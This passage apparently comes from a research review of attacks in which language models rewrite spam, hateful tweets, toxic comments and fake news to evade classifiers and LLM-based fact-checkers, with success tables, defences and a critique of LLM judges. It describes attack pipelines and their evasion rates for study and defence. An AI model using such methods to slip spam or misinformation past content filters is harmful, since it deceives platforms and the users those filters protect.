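Sultana and colleagues tested both on spam, hateful or offensive tweets, toxic comments and fake news. They used only texts from the harmful class, 300 from one of the two spam datasets and 100 from each of the other datasets. In the first four columns of results, the same model attacks and classifies. In the last column, GPT-4o runs Dynamic Deceptor against Llama.

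| Dataset | Llama, Dynamic | Llama, Static | GPT-4o, Dynamic | GPT-4o, Static | GPT-4o against Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SMS spam | 63.5% | 74.0% | 51.5% | 25.3% | 53.1% |
| Other spam | 61.3% | 75.4% | 47.4% | 44.1% | 47.8% |
| Hate speech | 98.9% | 89.7% | 96.8% | 92.0% | 93.1% |
| Toxic comments | 86.0% | 60.0% | 75.0% | 75.0% | 53.0% |
| Fake news | 100% | 100% | 65.5% | 63.1% | 60.9% |

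PromptAttack, an earlier method in which a model alters text under fixed instructions, never succeeded on more than 1.2% of the same samples. Small differences between the pipelines mean little, because Dynamic Deceptor succeeded on 75% of toxic comments in one set of results and 69% in another, both with GPT-4o and the same threshold.

### When the new label is right

Sultana and colleagues did not run a formal human evaluation, but they inspected rewrites themselves and found that hateful and toxic texts had often become less aggressive, which they call "neutralizing effects". One tweet rated someone out of ten and used a sexist insult. The red model's instructions were to remove the offensive language, and the rewrite replaced the insult with "this person". Toxicity depends largely on wording, so a classifier that no longer labels such a text offensive may well be correct.

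The fake news example has a similar problem. The source blamed a congressman for the federal loan guarantee to Solyndra, a failed solar company, and the rewrite said he "supported" it. The rewrite's claim is weaker, and someone would have to check it separately before calling it false.

Spam is different because its label depends on what the sender wants. One message asked the recipient to phone about a customer service announcement. The rewrite described a made-up change to a billing process but kept the phone number, so it could still be spam even though its meaning had changed. Many other spam rewrites replaced links and phone numbers with placeholders, which an attacker would have to fill in again.

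The billing message has a cosine similarity of only 0.29 to its source under the Universal Sentence Encoder, far below BAE's minimum of 0.8. Llama's hate speech rewrites averaged 0.10, yet Llama, used as the similarity checker, rated them 7.7 out of 10 on average. Sultana and colleagues argue that the encoder measures similarity less well than the language models do. It gives 0.82 to a pair of sentences calling a project a complete success and a complete failure, while GPT-4o scores the pair 1 out of 10. Encoders often miss antonyms, but that doesn't justify ignoring a very low score.

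Llama was a particularly lenient checker. It gave high scores to many of Static Deceptor's spam rewrites that contained only fragments of the source, which helps explain why the simpler pipeline beat the full one on spam. Sultana and colleagues recommend GPT-4o instead.

The researchers also tested Dynamic Deceptor's successful rewrites, unchanged, on other classifiers. Between 68% and 100% transferred, including every hate speech example. Word substitutions usually transfer much less well. The classifiers may share a weakness, or the rewrites may have removed the hatred from the tweets, in which case every accurate classifier will change its answer. Without human labels, high transfer rates can't show which explanation is correct.

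The defence results are just as ambiguous. A perplexity filter set to flag 1% of ordinary texts missed 91% to 100% of Dynamic Deceptor's rewrites, which is expected because the rewrites are fluent. Paraphrasing each input before classifying it restored the correct label for 16% to 25% of the spam rewrites, but for fewer than 5% of the hateful and toxic ones. Sultana and colleagues point out that paraphrasing by a language model tends to soften hateful text further. Paraphrasing also can't bring back an insult that the attack has removed.

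### Ten queries against fact-checking systems

*Agentic Adversarial Rewriting Exposes Architectural Vulnerabilities in Black-Box NLP Pipelines* (Bethany, Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack on systems that search for evidence about a claim and then judge whether the claim is true. One GPT-4o agent rewrites the claim, and a second revises the first one's instructions after each failure. The attack can query the target up to ten times and receives only a label each time.

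Bethany and colleagues ran it on 500 political claims. The success rates appear to be percentages of the claims that each system initially judged correctly. Sonar is a web-search model from Perplexity. The last column gives the best result of four character- and word-level attacks, including TextFooler and CLARE.

| Target | Both agents | Rewriting agent only | Best older attack |
|---|---|---|---|
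| Verifact | 40.3% | 35.9% | 2.2% |
| ICL | 30.4% | 20.1% | 3.9% |
| Sonar | 20.0% | 14.6% | 1.2% |
| ClaimBuster | 97.0% | 95.0% | 26.6% |

ClaimBuster is an older system that looks for matching words, and it often found no match for a rephrased claim. Bethany and colleagues counted "not enough information" as an error, so ClaimBuster's 97% figure is weak evidence about the other systems.

The older attacks also had ten queries, but they couldn't use them on the fact-checking systems, which don't provide the probabilities these attacks need. They queried a RoBERTa model instead and relied on the altered claims also fooling the fact-checking systems. Ten queries are also too few for TextFooler to rank every word of a typical claim, which is about 17 words long. Bethany and colleagues acknowledge the unequal access but argue that the results for the rewriting agent alone show the advantage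 of rewriting. Those results don't separate the effect of rewriting from the effect of access, because that agent also had up to ten tries at the real target.

Each rewrite had to pass four checks. Two used similarity scores from models unrelated to GPT-4o. For the other two, GPT-4o judged whether the core claim was unchanged, and GPT-4o mini judged coherence. The similarity scores are a partly independent safeguard, and their thresholds were based on three people's judgements of 200 rewritten claims. But those 200 did not include successful attacks, and nobody reviewed the successful ones afterwards.

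Successful rewrites used more hedging words, such as "might" and "reportedly". Bethany and colleagues treat this as a change of style, but it can change the correct answer. Suppose it is false that a governor closed forty hospitals. The claim that the governor "reportedly" closed them is still true if a newspaper reported it. Adding one such word may barely affect a similarity score.

As a defence, Bethany and colleagues had GPT-4o simplify each rewritten claim and remove ambiguous qualifiers. The attack's success rate fell from 30.4% to 10.6% on ICL and roughly halved on Verifact and Sonar. Simplification may have restored claims the attack had weakened, but it also made the sentences shorter and easier to match with evidence. The researchers did not test whether a rewrite that works against one system also works against another.

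### A comparison on the same target

*Attacking Misinformation Detection Using Adversarial Examples Generated by Language Models* (Przybyła, McGill and Saggion, 2024) provides a fairer comparison between its own attack, TREPAT, and BERT-Attack. Both attacks had access to the scores of the same BERT classifiers and were limited to 50 queries per text.

TREPAT uses a small language model to rephrase a text piece by piece. A simple version tries these rephrasings as they are. The full version splits them into separate changes, such as replacing "rise of" with "surge in" and "is resulting in" with "has caused". It then adds the changes one at a time, keeping at each step the five versions of the text that most lower the probability of the original label. Because it keeps the original wording wherever a change isn't needed, the full version falls between rewriting and substitution.

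| Text | Average words | BERT-Attack | TREPAT, simple | TREPAT, full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Possible propaganda | 24 | 34.6% | 56.3% | 38.7% |
| Claims with evidence | 41 | 30.9% | 64.4% | 44.4% |
| Twitter threads | 320 | 5.3% | 17.1% | 14.2% |
| News articles | 709 | 0% | 30.0% | 18.5% |

On news articles, BERT-Attack used all its queries without finding any adversarial texts. When Przybyła and colleagues had it pick words at random instead of ranking them, it succeeded on 11% of the articles. Part of TREPAT's lead on long texts therefore comes from skipping the ranking. With 250 queries, BeamAttack, a newer substitution attack, gained the advantage.

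On the propaganda texts, the simple version had a higher success rate but a much lower automatic similarity score (0.54, compared with 0.71 for the full version and 0.72 for BERT-Attack).

Two linguists also compared TREPAT's texts with those of the best substitution attack for each task and target, without knowing which was which. When they had a preference, they chose TREPAT's version as closer in meaning to the original 64% to 75% of the time. Results on naturalness were mixed, and for fact-checking they preferred the substituted text 60% of the time. Przybyła and colleagues found that the language model sometimes repeated information or words. It also replaced crude or sensitive wording with euphemisms, though TREPAT's limits on the size of a change removed most of these.

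### How well language models judge meaning

Chiang and Lee (2023) ran an early test in *Can Large Language Models Be an Alternative to Human Evaluation?*. They asked ChatGPT and three English teachers to rate from 1 to 5 how well altered AG News titles kept their meaning.

| Attack | Teachers | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 1.88 | 2.06 |
| PWWS | 1.85 | 2.49 |
| BAE | 3.02 | 3.71 |

ChatGPT was more lenient than the teachers but agreed with them that BAE's titles were the best. Hauser and colleagues' workers had ranked BAE last, but they rated single replacements instead of whole titles. Chiang and Lee argue that a judge's leniency doesn't matter as long as the same judge rates every system. That is true when comparing attacks, but leniency does matter inside an attack such as Dynamic Deceptor, where the score must pass a threshold and a lenient judge lets more bad rewrites through.

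Studies from 2026 mostly report agreement as Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ),

where pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. If two judges each accept 80% of rewrites, they will agree on 68% by chance alone. If they actually agree on 88%, κ is 0.20 / 0.32, or about 0.63.

In *Eliciting Intrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs via Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Attacks*, Sharma, Formento and Lomuscio (2026) altered questions to make a model give answers unsupported by the document it had been given. They used a Gemini model to check each new question, and accepted it only if the new question and the original entailed each other. This two-way test is stricter than requiring similarity, because a vaguer question may follow from the original without the original following from it.

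Two people checked 150 examples from these attacks. The Gemini model's judgments of whether the meaning had stayed the same agreed with theirs at a kappa of 0.680 for one person and 0.639 for the other, slightly above the value in the example.

Two other studies found similar agreement between people and language models on paraphrases that were apparently not selected for fooling a model. In *Brittlebench* (2026), GPT-4o's ratings had a weighted kappa of 0.678 with the average of three people's ratings. For *Hallucination-R1* (2026), graduate students judged 500 paraphrased questions and broadly agreed with the language models.

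A judge can be right about most rewrites in a mixed sample and still approve many invalid ones among the reported successes. In a hypothetical set of 100 rewrites, 80 keep the correct label, and four of these fool the classifier. The other 20 change the correct label. The classifier changes its answer on 12 of them, and the attack wrongly counts these 12 as successes. A judge that accepts 95% of the valid rewrites and 20% of the invalid ones is correct on 92 of the 100. But on average it approves 3.8 real successes and 2.4 false ones, so about 39% of the successes it approves are invalid.

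Repeated attempts add to the problem, because the attack stops at the first text that passes both tests, and Dynamic Deceptor also uses the judge's verdict to improve the next attempt. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found a related weakness in models that judge harmfulness, which can do well on ordinary data but not on adversarial outputs.

Another option is to have a different model classify the altered text, which tests the label directly. Guo and colleagues did this with GPT-4o for five substitution attacks on BERT. For every attack on both MR and IMDB, the share of texts that GPT-4o gave the original label was within about four percentage points of the share that people did, although the people saw texts made with a larger query budget. This check is less useful when the target is a strong language model, because the model doing the checking may make the same mistake.

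Human checks need not cost much more than the attacks. Bethany and colleagues spent $150 to $250 on each system they attacked, and Chiang and Lee paid an English teacher $140 to rate 200 short stories. The attack on Verifact produced fewer texts than that, about 166 successful rewrites, and most were only a sentence or two long.
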